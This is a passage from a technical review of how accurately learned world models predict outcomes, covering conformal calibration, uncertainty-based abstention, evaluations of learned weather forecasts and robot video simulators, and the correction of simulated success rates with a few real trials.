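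Mittal and Gupta restored coverage to about 91 percent by weighting each calibration error by how much more often its case would occur under the new policy. If the estimated weights are slightly off, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the intended mix of cases and the mix the weights produce. Weighting also reduced the effective sample size from 500 calibration cases to about 73. When they capped the largest weights to limit this reduction, coverage fell to 83.8 percent.

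If only five of the fruit robot's 99 recorded grips were fast and the new planner always grips fast, reweighting would give the slow grips zero weight. That would leave five cases, and the method would correctly return no finite margin at α = 0.1. With enough fast grips, the margin would be finite, but it would be misleading if operators had gripped fast only when the fruit was dry. Reweighting assumes that the same input and action lead to the same distribution of outcomes before and after the change, and this assumption fails if the input doesn't include moisture.

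The world can also change independently of the planner. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes a way to handle measurable changes, such as denser traffic. A generative model produces synthetic data for the current density, and a more cautious form of conformal prediction allows for the gap between synthetic and real data. The method kept plans safe in a traffic simulator, but its guarantee holds only if the generative model's error stays within a limit.

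### Margins for whole rollouts

A 90 percent margin at each of ten steps doesn't give a 90 percent chance that the whole rollout stays within its margins. To get that chance, engineers can record the largest error in each of 99 complete rollouts and apply the same ranking to those 99 numbers. Dividing each error by the typical error at that step keeps the margins for early steps from becoming needlessly wide. Each case has to be a whole rollout because the steps of one rollout start from the same point and often share a mistake, so a thousand steps from one recording count as far fewer than a thousand cases.

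Singh tried a simpler correction that multiplies the ensemble's spread by a different factor at each horizon. Covering 68 percent of errors required a factor of about 7 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps, so no single factor would have worked. Factors fitted on nine recordings brought coverage on the tenth close to 68 percent at every horizon. But at 100 steps, twice the corrected spread covered only 84 percent of errors, not the 95 percent expected under a normal distribution, because very large errors were too common. For models tested on recordings left out of their training, only 72 of 180 separate checks came close enough to the target.

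Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, sets an error limit and estimates how many steps a rollout can run before exceeding it. Wang calculates this estimate from the one-step error and the rate at which errors grow, then corrects it with a conformal factor. Wang found no violations in 50 audits, which is still consistent with a violation rate of up to 5.8 percent.

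### Declining to use a prediction

A system can also abstain by withholding its most uncertain predictions. This only requires ranking predictions by their likely error, and disagreement ranks errors better than it measures their size. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes cutting training rollouts short where an ensemble became uncertain. In the example shown, the resulting model kept a robot's pose coherent for 160 steps, while a model trained on eight-step rollouts had lost coherence by step 96.

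In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues use abstention to decide which rollouts an agent should learn from. They estimate the knowledge boundary, the edge of the region where a world model predicts reliably, from the disagreement among five small networks trained alongside DreamerV3. A simulated state counts as risky if the networks' disagreement about it is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step, and the system discards any rollout in which at least a quarter of the states are risky. The agent also receives an exploration bonus for disagreement, so that it collects data near the boundary.

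In a driving simulator, the method earned an average reward of 476 and drove 502 metres, compared with 375 and 391 metres for DreamerV3. Filtering rollouts without the exploration bonus also beat DreamerV3. But crash intensity was higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, so a better average reward didn't mean safer driving.

These results show that the filter helps training, but not that it finds the true boundary. Its threshold is relative, so if every rollout is badly wrong at step 10 and the networks disagree about all of them equally, none stands out. Liu and colleagues also report that disagreement rose steadily along rollouts on all four benchmarks, while Berger and colleagues found that it stayed low or fell as errors grew. This conflict is unresolved, but it may arise because the two groups trained their ensembles to predict different quantities.

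In *When Should a World Model Move?*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask for evidence from real outcomes before using a model's prediction. By default, they predict no change, which is often hard to beat. If a shop's stock of an item has a 0.6 probability of staying the same, predicting "no change" gives the lowest expected absolute error, even when a model's estimate of that probability is exactly right. In inventory data from the retailer JD.com, models predicted fairly well whether stock would change, but their predictions of the new amount were slightly worse than "no change" at every horizon.

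The method sorts cases into groups before calibration. In each group, it uses independent data to measure how much the model's prediction reduces the loss compared with "no change", and it uses the model only if

average gain − B√(2 log(G/δ)/n) > 0.

Here B is the largest possible loss, G is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration cases in the group, and δ is the accepted chance that any approved group is no better off. With B = 1, three groups and δ = 0.05, an average gain of 0.05 passes only if the group has at least about 3,300 calibration cases.

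On 28,684 monthly data series, the method departed from "no change" in 14.0 percent of cases and had an average loss of 0.588, compared with 0.599 for never departing and 0.621 for always departing. The predictions repeated the previous year's pattern, so this tested the decision rule more than a learned world model. In a small navigation game with a model learned from recorded actions, the rule cut the loss from 0.185 to 0.122. Always using the model would have cut it to 0.094, because the rule rejected predictions about moving forward that would have helped. The rule's guarantee covers the average gain in each approved group, so individual predictions can still be much worse than "no change".

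### Whether a model's uncertainty shows where it is wrong

A model's uncertainty estimates are often good enough to show which rollouts to check first. In Singh's tests, disagreement ranked errors better than counting how many steps ahead the prediction was. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) warns that common measures can miss transitions the training data don't support and can fail to account for how uncertainty accumulates along a rollout. It proposes tracking how much experience supports each transition, and reports better detection of drifting rollouts in a comparison of 17 measures.

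No uncertainty measure can be relied on to find every error, because it can use only what the model receives and has learned. If a wet plum and a dry one produce the same camera image, any uncertainty computed from that image is the same for both. High uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a rollout, but low uncertainty is much weaker evidence that the rollout is accurate.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends deciding in advance whether a system with low confidence should shorten the rollout, value the plan more cautiously, ask for data, switch to a fallback policy or stop safely. It also recommends checking confidence again after every change of policy. Those responses don't help when the model is confident but wrong, so engineers should also run real tests on some of the rollouts with high confidence. If they tested only the uncertain ones, the fruit robot might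 try many figs but never a fast grip on a wet plum.

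## How rollouts have compared with what happened in weather and robotics

Weather forecasters test learned rollouts every day by comparing published forecasts with the weather that follows. Robot developers have to run a real robot for each comparison, and often need a person to reset the scene. They have made far fewer comparisons, with more mixed results.

### How forecasters score a rollout

A learned forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Weather centres make it by combining measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with a short earlier forecast. The learned model then steps forward six or twelve hours at a time, for ten or fifteen days. When each predicted date arrives, forecasters compare the rollout with the new analysis or with direct measurements. Where measurements are sparse, the analysis relies heavily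 on a model, so comparing the rollout with it partly means comparing two predictions.

Early learned weather models such as GraphCast (2023) were trained to minimise squared error. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two cases, with a half-strength storm on each side. That forecast matches neither possible outcome and understates the storm's strength.

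*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2024) presents GenCast, which avoids this by drawing one possible state of the atmosphere at each 12-hour step. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast, and repeating the forecast 50 times gives an ensemble. The storm would pass to the north at full strength in about half of the runs, and to the south in the others.

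The researchers compared GenCast with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as wind speed:

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ · average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Here y is the observed value, the x's are the values in the different runs, and the second average covers all pairs of runs, including each run paired with itself. Lower scores are better. If two runs give winds of 20 and 30 metres per second and the real wind is 25, the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If both runs had given 30, it would be 5. The second term lowers the score when the runs differ, but spreading them too widely increases the first term by more than the second.

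GenCast beat the physics-based European ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast length when tested on weather from 2019, a year it hadn't trained on. Its probabilities were also well calibrated. The real weather should look like one more run of a calibrated ensemble, so the observed value should fall outside the range of 50 runs in about 2 of every 51 forecasts. GenCast did about as well as the European ensemble on checks of this kind, or better. These results support its stated probabilities as well as its average forecast.

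### Hurricanes in 2026

The 2019 test was retrospective. Live forecasts are stronger evidence because nobody can adjust a model to fit an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Google DeepMind now has a record of live hurricane forecasts. Its model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools.

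The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). Through 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts did, with errors up to 30 percent smaller at five days. The error is the distance between the predicted and real positions of the storm's centre, so a typical miss of 300 kilometres would shrink to 210. The model predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

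This result is impressive because the center's forecasters can consult many models, including this one, before they issue a forecast. But the sample is smaller than it looks, because a part-season contains a limited number of storms and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share their errors. The comparison also uses average errors, which are a poor guide to accuracy on a very unusual storm.

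### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested that case directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (*PNAS*, 2025). They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above, and for others they removed such storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

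The version trained without any strong storms couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker storms. The usual scores would not have revealed this failure, because all the versions were about equally accurate on global weather. Versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean did better, and showed some skill with Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

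Later work supports this distinction. In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as any storm in GraphCast's training data had brought to that region. Sun and colleagues found in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025) that GraphCast still forecast the storm eight days ahead. They attributed this to its training on similar storms in other parts of the world, and found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared several learned models with the European centre's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind, and the physics-based model did better on all three.

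Those tests used earlier models than the one that did so well in 2026, and the hurricane forecasting record doesn't contradict their results. When Google DeepMind introduced its cyclone model in June 2025, it said it had trained the model on nearly 5,000 observed storms from the previous 45 years. Many of those storms were very strong, so the model can forecast strong hurricanes well without extrapolating, though it would have to extrapolate for a hurricane stronger than any on record.

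### The missing butterfly effect

A model can also forecast well but respond wrongly to small changes. In physics-based simulations, a tiny disturbance grows very fast at first, which is why meteorologists expect detailed forecasts to fail after about two weeks however good the measurements are. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig tested whether a learned model reproduces this growth. When they disturbed its starting state by about as much as today's measurement errors, the disturbance grew roughly as it does in physics-based models. Much smaller disturbances did not show the fast early growth. If the atmosphere behaved like the learned model, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

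Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They searched for small changes to the starting state that would make GraphCast's forecasts match what later happened. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. But the search used the later weather, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. When they gave the same starting states to a different learned model, the error fell by at most 21 percent, so much of the original gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's errors. Selz and Craig's result is another reason for caution, since a model that damps tiny disturbances may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

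The problem has limited practical effect on forecasts, because today's measurement errors are much larger than those at which it appears. GenCast also draws new random values at every step, so its runs diverge even when they start from the same state. But the finding matters for planning, which requires the model to respond correctly when somebody changes something, not just to continue from the present state. Good forecasts are only indirect evidence that it will.

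### Ranking robot policies in generated video

Robot developers compare rollouts with reality through paired trials, running the same test from the same starting situation in the model and on a real robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Google DeepMind reports that its simulator ranked eight policies well but predicted success rates that were too low. The team tested the policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, covering five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulated trials ran in closed loop, with the policy choosing movements based on generated camera images and the model generating new images in response.

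The team scored the ranking with a measure that penalises putting two policies in the wrong order more heavily when their real success rates are further apart. For each policy, it finds all the others that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest real difference in success rate. It then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80, 60 and 58 percent of the time. If the simulator swaps the last two, the score is (0 + 0.02 + 0.02)/3, or about 0.013, compared with about 0.13 if it swaps the first two.

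The team also tested unfamiliar scenes. It edited camera images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up, and then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator put these changes in nearly the right order of difficulty, with a ranking score of 0.06. The soft toys lowered success the least and the new objects the most. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests on only a handful of conditions. With four or five unrelated pairs of numbers, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance between 6 and 14 percent of the time.

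The videos also helped explain some of the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object. A developer can use such a clue to decide what training data to collect, even if the predicted failure rate is wrong.

In other videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The team reports that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and that it still aims to extend consistent video from several camera views from eight seconds to a minute or more.

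### What WMBench's 324,000 rollouts are

Other video models have overestimated how often robots succeed. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents WMBench, a test built on 2,989 pairs of trajectories from eight tasks. About half of the real recordings come from people steering robots. The rest come from robot policies and include both successes and failures. When policies ran in closed loop inside models entered in a public competition, the predicted success rates were often too high. Ma and colleagues' own model came closer to the real rates.

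The 324,000 rollouts in the paper's headline figure are short segments of simulated video, not real robot trials. The researchers sampled them from the entries of more than 100 competition teams and chained 20 to 30 together to make each complete episode, for a total of roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. The segments within an episode are not independent predictions, because each one after the first starts from the output of the one before.

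Human annotators then scored each episode from 0 to 3. An episode that reached the same outcome as the real robot scored 3 if it also looked right and 2 if it didn't. An episode with the wrong outcome scored 1 if it was stable and followed the robot's movements, and 0 if the images became incoherent. The average score therefore combines correct outcomes with visual quality, and a model that got every outcome wrong could still average 1 if its videos were convincing.

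One of the paper's main findings is that measures of visual fidelity tracked the human scores closely, with an average correlation of 0.78 across competition entries. Part of that agreement arises because the annotators gave points for visual quality. The correlation doesn't conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that image accuracy didn't help identify which decisions to trust. Two other automatic measures, of how stable a scene looks, were misleading. They had correlations of about −0.4 with the human scores, because a model can do well on them by producing a still image.

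Ma and colleagues also trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to replace the annotators. It gave the same score as the annotators for 87.8 percent of more than 5,000 videos. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The vision-language model's scoring errors add to the world model's errors.

### Missed grasps that turned into successes

Developers have to test a model on many failures to find out whether it can predict them. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 335 recorded episodes of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts, and about 40 percent of the attempts in the human-operated episodes failed. Each model received the opening image and the recorded actions, and generated video of what would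 follow. In one example, the real gripper closed without catching the fruit, but the robot in the generated video picked it up.

Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on a robot called the AgiBot G2. The overall score in the table averages three measures: whether each attempt ended in the right physical state, whether the robot and objects were in the right places along the way, and whether the areas around them looked right. The outcome score is the first measure alone. All scores run from 0 to 100.

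| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full episode | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |

Cosmos 3 was second best over 30 seconds and worst over full episodes, so choosing a model by a short test can lead to the wrong choice for a long task. GE-Sim 2.0's performance fell much less over full episodes. But its developers had pretrained it on data from an earlier AgiBot robot, and on a less similar robot its lead over the next-best model shrank from 20 points to 7.

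The models were much better at showing the robot's arm than at showing what the arm did to things. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for arm position and 45 for object position, and IRASim scored 79 and 29. In one episode, a model followed the arm closely but showed a drawer still open that the real robot had closed. The arm's path follows almost directly from the commands, whereas the drawer's movement depends on friction and exactly where the gripper touches it.

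Even the outcome scores may be too high. A vision-language model produced them by answering yes or no to statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". Duan and colleagues tested it on 40 real attempts that had changed the state of the scene, ten from each task. They replaced the final image of each attempt with an earlier one, for which the statement about the new state should have been false. The outcome score should have fallen to zero, but it fell by only 68 percent on average. If the model accepts false statements as often with generated video, a score in the thirties could be very weak evidence that predicted outcomes are right. However, people comparing pairs of predictions agreed with the benchmark's measures about nine times in ten, so the scores are probably better for comparing world models than for estimating the share of outcomes that one gets right.

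### What recorded actions give away

Open-loop replay, the method behind WorldOracle, can make a world model look better than it is. The person or policy that chose the recorded actions was watching what really happened, so the actions can contain clues about the outcome. Duan and colleagues note that their recordings of a robot policy contain hesitation, jitter and corrections, and a correction is a sign that something went wrong.

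Suppose that four in ten of the fruit robot's grips fail. After nine in ten failures the robot reopens its gripper and reaches back, and it also does this after one in twenty successes. A predictor that paid no attention to the fruit, and simply predicted failure whenever the robot reached back, would be right

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.93

of the time. A planner comparing grips before making one has no such clue, because the corrections haven't happened yet.

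The recorded grip may give another hint. If the data contain the gripper's measured width instead of the commanded width, fingers that stop 6 centimetres apart are probably holding an orange, and fingers that meet are holding nothing.

A world model can make more use of these hints when it receives more actions at once. One that generates a few seconds of video from a block of actions can use later actions in the block when generating earlier frames. WorldOracle's models got many outcomes wrong despite any help from these hints, so their failures are informative. Good scores on replayed actions need more scrutiny because the hints may have raised them.

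Closed-loop trials avoid the problem because the policy reacts to the simulated scene, not the real one. Developers could also choose a sequence of actions before the simulated and real runs start, then have the real robot carry it out without corrections. This would test what a planner needs to know, but only for tasks that a robot can attempt without sensory feedback.

### Learning about failure without recordings of it

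*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026) reports one of the closest matches so far between predicted and real success rates. The developers first trained its world model, HF-WM, on 45,000 robot recordings and 83,000 recordings of people handling objects. Most robot recordings show successes, so the developers then altered the actions in them, for example by making the gripper reopen halfway through a lift or shifting the arm to one side.

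Nobody had recorded the outcomes of these altered actions, so the model generated four videos for each, and two automatic judges scored them. One scored whether the robot followed the altered actions, and the other whether the events were physically plausible. Training favoured the videos with the best scores. Before this stage, the model showed a cup hanging in the air after the gripper released it. After this stage, it showed the cup falling. Training on these scores teaches the model to generate outcomes that a judge rates as plausible. When several outcomes are plausible, the one it generates may differ from what would really happen.

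The developers then tested HF-WM on six robot policies, with 90 real sessions for each. The model generated a video from each session's opening image and recorded actions, and GPT-5 judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.4 percentage points on average. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real totals differed by one success.

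The 2.4-point gap is smaller than the difference that might separate two rounds of real trials. If a policy succeeds half the time, two sets of 90 real sessions, each with its own random starts, would typically differ by about six points. HF-WM could come closer because it received the same starting scenes and the actions the robots had taken, including any corrections. The result therefore shows that the model can reconstruct these sessions well in aggregate, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the model would predict a policy's success rate before anyone had run that policy.

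### Why a high correlation can mislead

The correlation of 0.983 is based on only six policies. If we treat them as a random sample of policies, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.998. That still indicates a strong relationship, but new policies may not resemble these six.

The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. If the errors in a simulator's predicted success rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the policies' real rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation will be about 0.99. If a developer uses the same simulator to compare versions of one policy whose real rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation will be about 0.71, even though the simulator is equally accurate. Developers usually want help comparing similar policies, since they can often tell a very good policy from a very bad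 one without a simulator.

Correlation also ignores any error that shifts or scales all the rates together. Let s be a policy's real success rate, a the share of real successes that the simulator shows as successes, and f the share of real failures that it shows as successes. Then

predicted rate = a·s + f·(1 − s) = f + (a − f)·s.

If a and f are the same for every policy, the predicted success rate is a straight-line function of the actual rate. With enough trials, the correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct whenever a is larger than f. The predicted rates for individual policies can still be inaccurate. With a = 1 and f = 0.5, half of all failures look like successes, so policies with actual success rates of 20, 40 and 60 percent have predicted rates of 60, 70 and 80 percent. With a = 0.7 and f = 0, the predicted rates for the same policies are 14, 28 and 42 percent.

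The formula fits both kinds of bias in the robot results. If objects in a simulator slip or deform for no reason, some attempts that would succeed in reality fail in simulation, which would make the predicted success rates too low, as in the Veo study. If the simulator turns missed grasps into successful ones, the rates would be too high, as with the models in the WMBench competition. Because the bias can go either way, an engineer can't correct a new simulator's rates by assuming, for example, that they are always too high.

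The ranking can fail when a or f differs between policies. Suppose policy A succeeds 60 percent of the time and fails by reaching for the wrong object, which the simulator always shows correctly. Policy B succeeds 50 percent of the time and fails by just missing the fruit, which the simulator shows as a success half the time. The simulator would predict success rates of 60 percent for A and 75 percent for B, so a developer who trusted it would choose the worse policy. This is a realistic risk because training often changes the kinds of failures a policy makes as well as their frequency.

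Choosing between single actions is harder than ranking policies, because errors can't average out over many trials. When HF-WM was used to choose among four candidate movements at each step, on 90 tasks in a physics simulator, the success rate rose from 27.8 to 30.0 percent. Some of the candidates may have been nearly the same, and a separate model scored the predicted outcomes, so errors in the rollouts may not be the only reason the gain was small. Still, the correlation of 0.983 across policies would have led one to expect a much larger gain.

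### Eight failed episodes, replayed 40 times

A false success does the most damage when a policy trains on it, because the policy then learns to repeat the mistake. In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for such errors in a system that trains a robot inside a world model. The system rewinds the model to earlier moments of an attempt, tries different actions, and trains the policy on those that led to success. One of its tasks is to push blocks out of a Jenga tower without knocking it down.

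The researchers took eight real attempts that had failed and replayed the recorded actions of each in the world model five times. Their reward model, which classifies rollouts as successes or failures, classified all 40 as failures. But five replays of one episode share the same starting scene and actions, so they are far from independent. If we count eight cases, zero errors is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a false-success rate of up to 31 percent. Forty independent cases would have lowered that limit to about 7 percent. The check also included no successful attempts, so a system that classified every rollout as a failure would have passed it.

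The images drifted even in these short rollouts, which lasted 5 to 9 seconds. The average pixel error rose from 6.8 in the first quarter to 11.8 in the last. Luo and colleagues give this as a reason to restart rollouts from real observations instead of running long ones.

Their results on the real robot are better evidence that the model was useful. Over eight hours of training, the policy's success rate at tossing a ball into a bucket rose from 25.6 to 40 percent while the researchers kept retraining the world model on the robot's latest attempts. When they left the world model unchanged, the policy reached only 26.7 percent. Each version had 90 trials, with 36 successes against 24, so chance may account for part of the difference. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that an improving policy moves into situations that the old data don't cover.

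### Why the weather record is stronger

Forecasters have far more outcomes to learn from than robot developers do. A global weather model that runs four times a day produces nearly 1,500 forecasts a year, each covering the whole planet. Errors in neighbouring places are correlated, so the measurements are not all independent evidence, but they still provide far more evidence than 335 robot episodes. Forecasts are also easier to score. Forecasters can subtract the observed wind speed from the predicted one, while robot developers need a person or another model to judge whether the towel in a rollout is hanging on the rack.

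A forecaster's choices don't affect the weather, so a weather model's accuracy on past ordinary days is a fair guide to its accuracy on the next one. The past accuracy of a robot's world model becomes a weaker guide whenever a new planner or policy chooses different actions.

This difference also determines how quickly people can come to trust a new model. A weather centre can run a new model on past years kept out of its training and compare the results with what happened, because the weather would have been the same whatever anyone had forecast. A robot developer can't test a new policy this way on old recordings. The new policy would have acted differently, and nobody knows what would have followed, so each new policy needs new trials.

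In both weather and robotics, rollouts have been least reliable for events that are rare in the training data. Robot developers can produce more of these events deliberately, for example by making a gripper miss an orange 500 times in an afternoon or two, whereas forecasters can't create a Category 5 hurricane. Duan and colleagues did something similar for their AgiBot training data, in which about 20 percent of the attempts failed or went badly. The models trained on these data still got many outcomes wrong, so adding failures at that rate was not enough.

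## Using a few real trials to correct many simulated ones

A simulator that gets a policy's success rate wrong can still help engineers estimate the true rate if they repeat a random sample of the simulated trials in reality and measure how far off the simulator was. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. They have used it where a computer can label many examples but people can check only a few, such as when classifying galaxies as spiral or not. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots under the name SureSim.

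### Correcting the estimate for fast grips

The method has four steps:

1. Draw a large random collection of the cases the policy will face, such as fruits in various positions.
2. Simulate all of them and average the results.
3. Pick a few of the cases at random and carry them out in reality too, as paired trials.
4. Average the difference between the real and simulated results in the paired trials, and add it to the simulated average.

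If f is a simulated result, y a real one, N the number of simulations and n the number of paired trials, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ f + (1/n) · Σ (y − f),

where the first sum covers the simulations and the second covers the paired trials.

Suppose the fruit robot's camera-based model simulates 10,000 fast grips and 95 percent succeed. In 40 paired trials, 38 grips succeed in the model and 28 succeed on the real robot. The average gap is (28 − 38)/40 = −0.25, so the corrected estimate of the success rate is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

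The 40 real grips alone would also have given 0.70, because the model's success rate on those 40 fruits was the same as its overall rate. But suppose the random draw had picked harder fruits, with 36 simulated successes and 26 real ones. The real grips alone would then give 0.65. The gap is still −0.25, so the corrected estimate stays at 0.70. The method can adjust for the unlucky draw because the model's success rate on those fruits is also below its overall rate.

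The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the simulator is, because the same bias appears in the paired trials. This holds only if operators pick the paired trials at random. If they picked only dry fruit, the check would not correct the misleading 0.95.

### Why the simulator has to be right about individual cases

Running more simulations removes nearly all the uncertainty about the simulated average, but the gap still comes from only 40 trials. When every result is a success (1) or a failure (0), the difference y − f is zero if the model and reality agree and 1 or −1 if they don't. Its variance is therefore

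share of disagreements − (average gap)².

The variance for the real grips alone is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Whether using the simulations gives a lower variance depends on which grips failed in the model. The table shows approximate 95 percent intervals, which ignore the small uncertainty in the simulated average.

| Method | Disagreements | Variance | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real grips alone | – | 0.21 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
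| Corrected, both simulated failures also failed in reality | 10 of 40 | 0.19 | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Corrected, both simulated failures succeeded in reality | 14 of 40 | 0.29 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

The totals are 38 and 28 in both corrected cases. In the better case, the simulations substitute for about 11 percent of the real trials. In the worse case, the engineers should have ignored the simulations. If real and simulated results have equal variance, the simulations help only when the correlation between the two across individual cases exceeds one half.

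The robot's original model receives only the grip speed, so it gives every fast grip the same 0.95 chance. Subtracting 0.95 from every real result doesn't change how much the results vary, so even with a million rollouts from that model, the interval would be exactly as wide as it is with the real grips alone.

The intervals in the table assume normally distributed errors, which is risky with few trials. SureSim uses a method whose guarantee holds for any number of trials and any scores between 0 and 1, as long as the cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

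### How many real trials SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm, a physics simulator and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. For extra simulations, they used objects from an existing digital collection. They scored each trial 0.5 for a successful grasp and 1 for completing the task.

The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90 percent interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Reaching the same width without simulation would have taken about 80 real trials, so SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by roughly a quarter. For a second, more general policy, the correlation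 was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 percent. That policy's interval stopped narrowing after about 500 extra simulations because almost all the remaining uncertainty was about the gap between real and simulated scores.

The benefit disappeared when the researchers dropped one of the second policy's four starting positions. That position was hard in both simulation and reality, which accounted for much of the correlation between simulated and real results. Among the three easier positions, the correlation was about −0.05, and no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone. The robot, policy and simulator were the same as before, so a developer can't assume that a reduction in the number of real trials needed for one mix of cases will hold for another.

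A real object never starts exactly where its simulated copy does, and a difference of a centimetre can change whether a grasp succeeds. Badithela and colleagues therefore ran each simulated trial from 20 positions within a two-centimetre square and averaged the scores.

The experiments don't fully meet the method's assumption, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. The researchers filtered out simulated objects with no real counterpart, but nothing guarantees that the rest were as hard to grasp as the real objects. If they were easier, the corrected estimate would be too high. The researchers say no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists yet.

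### Correcting learned video models

Badithela and colleagues obtained SureSim's published savings with a physics simulator and leave learned video models to future work. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a small number of paired real rollouts to calibrate simulated estimates, but its simulated scenes are 3D reconstructions of real ones rather than scenes generated by a video world model.

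Video models would be quicker to set up for a new scene, but they may not track individual cases well enough. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real performance across several tasks, in support of using its model as a stand-in for reality. However, those correlations compare policies' overall results, and the correction needs agreement trial by trial.

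*WorldLine* (2026) tested several video simulators. Each received an opening image and a sequence of actions, and a vision-language model judged whether the generated video showed a success. The best simulator matched the real outcome in 74 percent of cases. If its errors were split evenly between false successes and false failures, the variance of the gap between real and simulated results would be 0.26. The variance of real success-or-failure results is never more than 0.25, so for any policy the correction would make the interval wider than using the real trials alone. If all the errors were false successes, the variance of the gap would be about 0.19 and the simulations could help, because a one-sided bias is easier to correct than scattered errors.

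Engineers can also give the simulations less weight. If half the real and half the simulated trials succeed, 74 percent agreement means a correlation of 0.48. Multiplying every simulated result by 0.48 before applying the correction would cut the variance to 77 percent of the variance from real trials alone. But this requires knowing the right weight, and estimating it from the same few trials can make the interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method, and their results suggest that its intervals can miss the true value more often as simulations are added.

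Engineers have to measure the gap between predicted and actual success rates separately for each policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares video models with an ordinary simulator, standing in for reality, on eight policies and 300 starting states. The three strongest policies succeeded 79, 82 and 85 percent of the time in the simulator. One video model underestimated these rates by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points, respectively, so it ranked the best policy last of the three. Adding the 12 points measured on the first policy to the estimate for the third would still leave it about 6 points too low. The paper's own model had an average error of only 2.8 points and ranked all eight policies correctly.

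Correcting the average bias can also miss errors that cancel out. *DreamTrue* (2026) tests a video model on 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy, again using an ordinary simulator for comparison. The model's average bias was only 0.42 percentage points, but its error in a typical combination was 7.08 points. Correcting the average bias would barely change the predictions, and a developer who cared about one hard task would need paired trials of that task.

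### Checking after every trial

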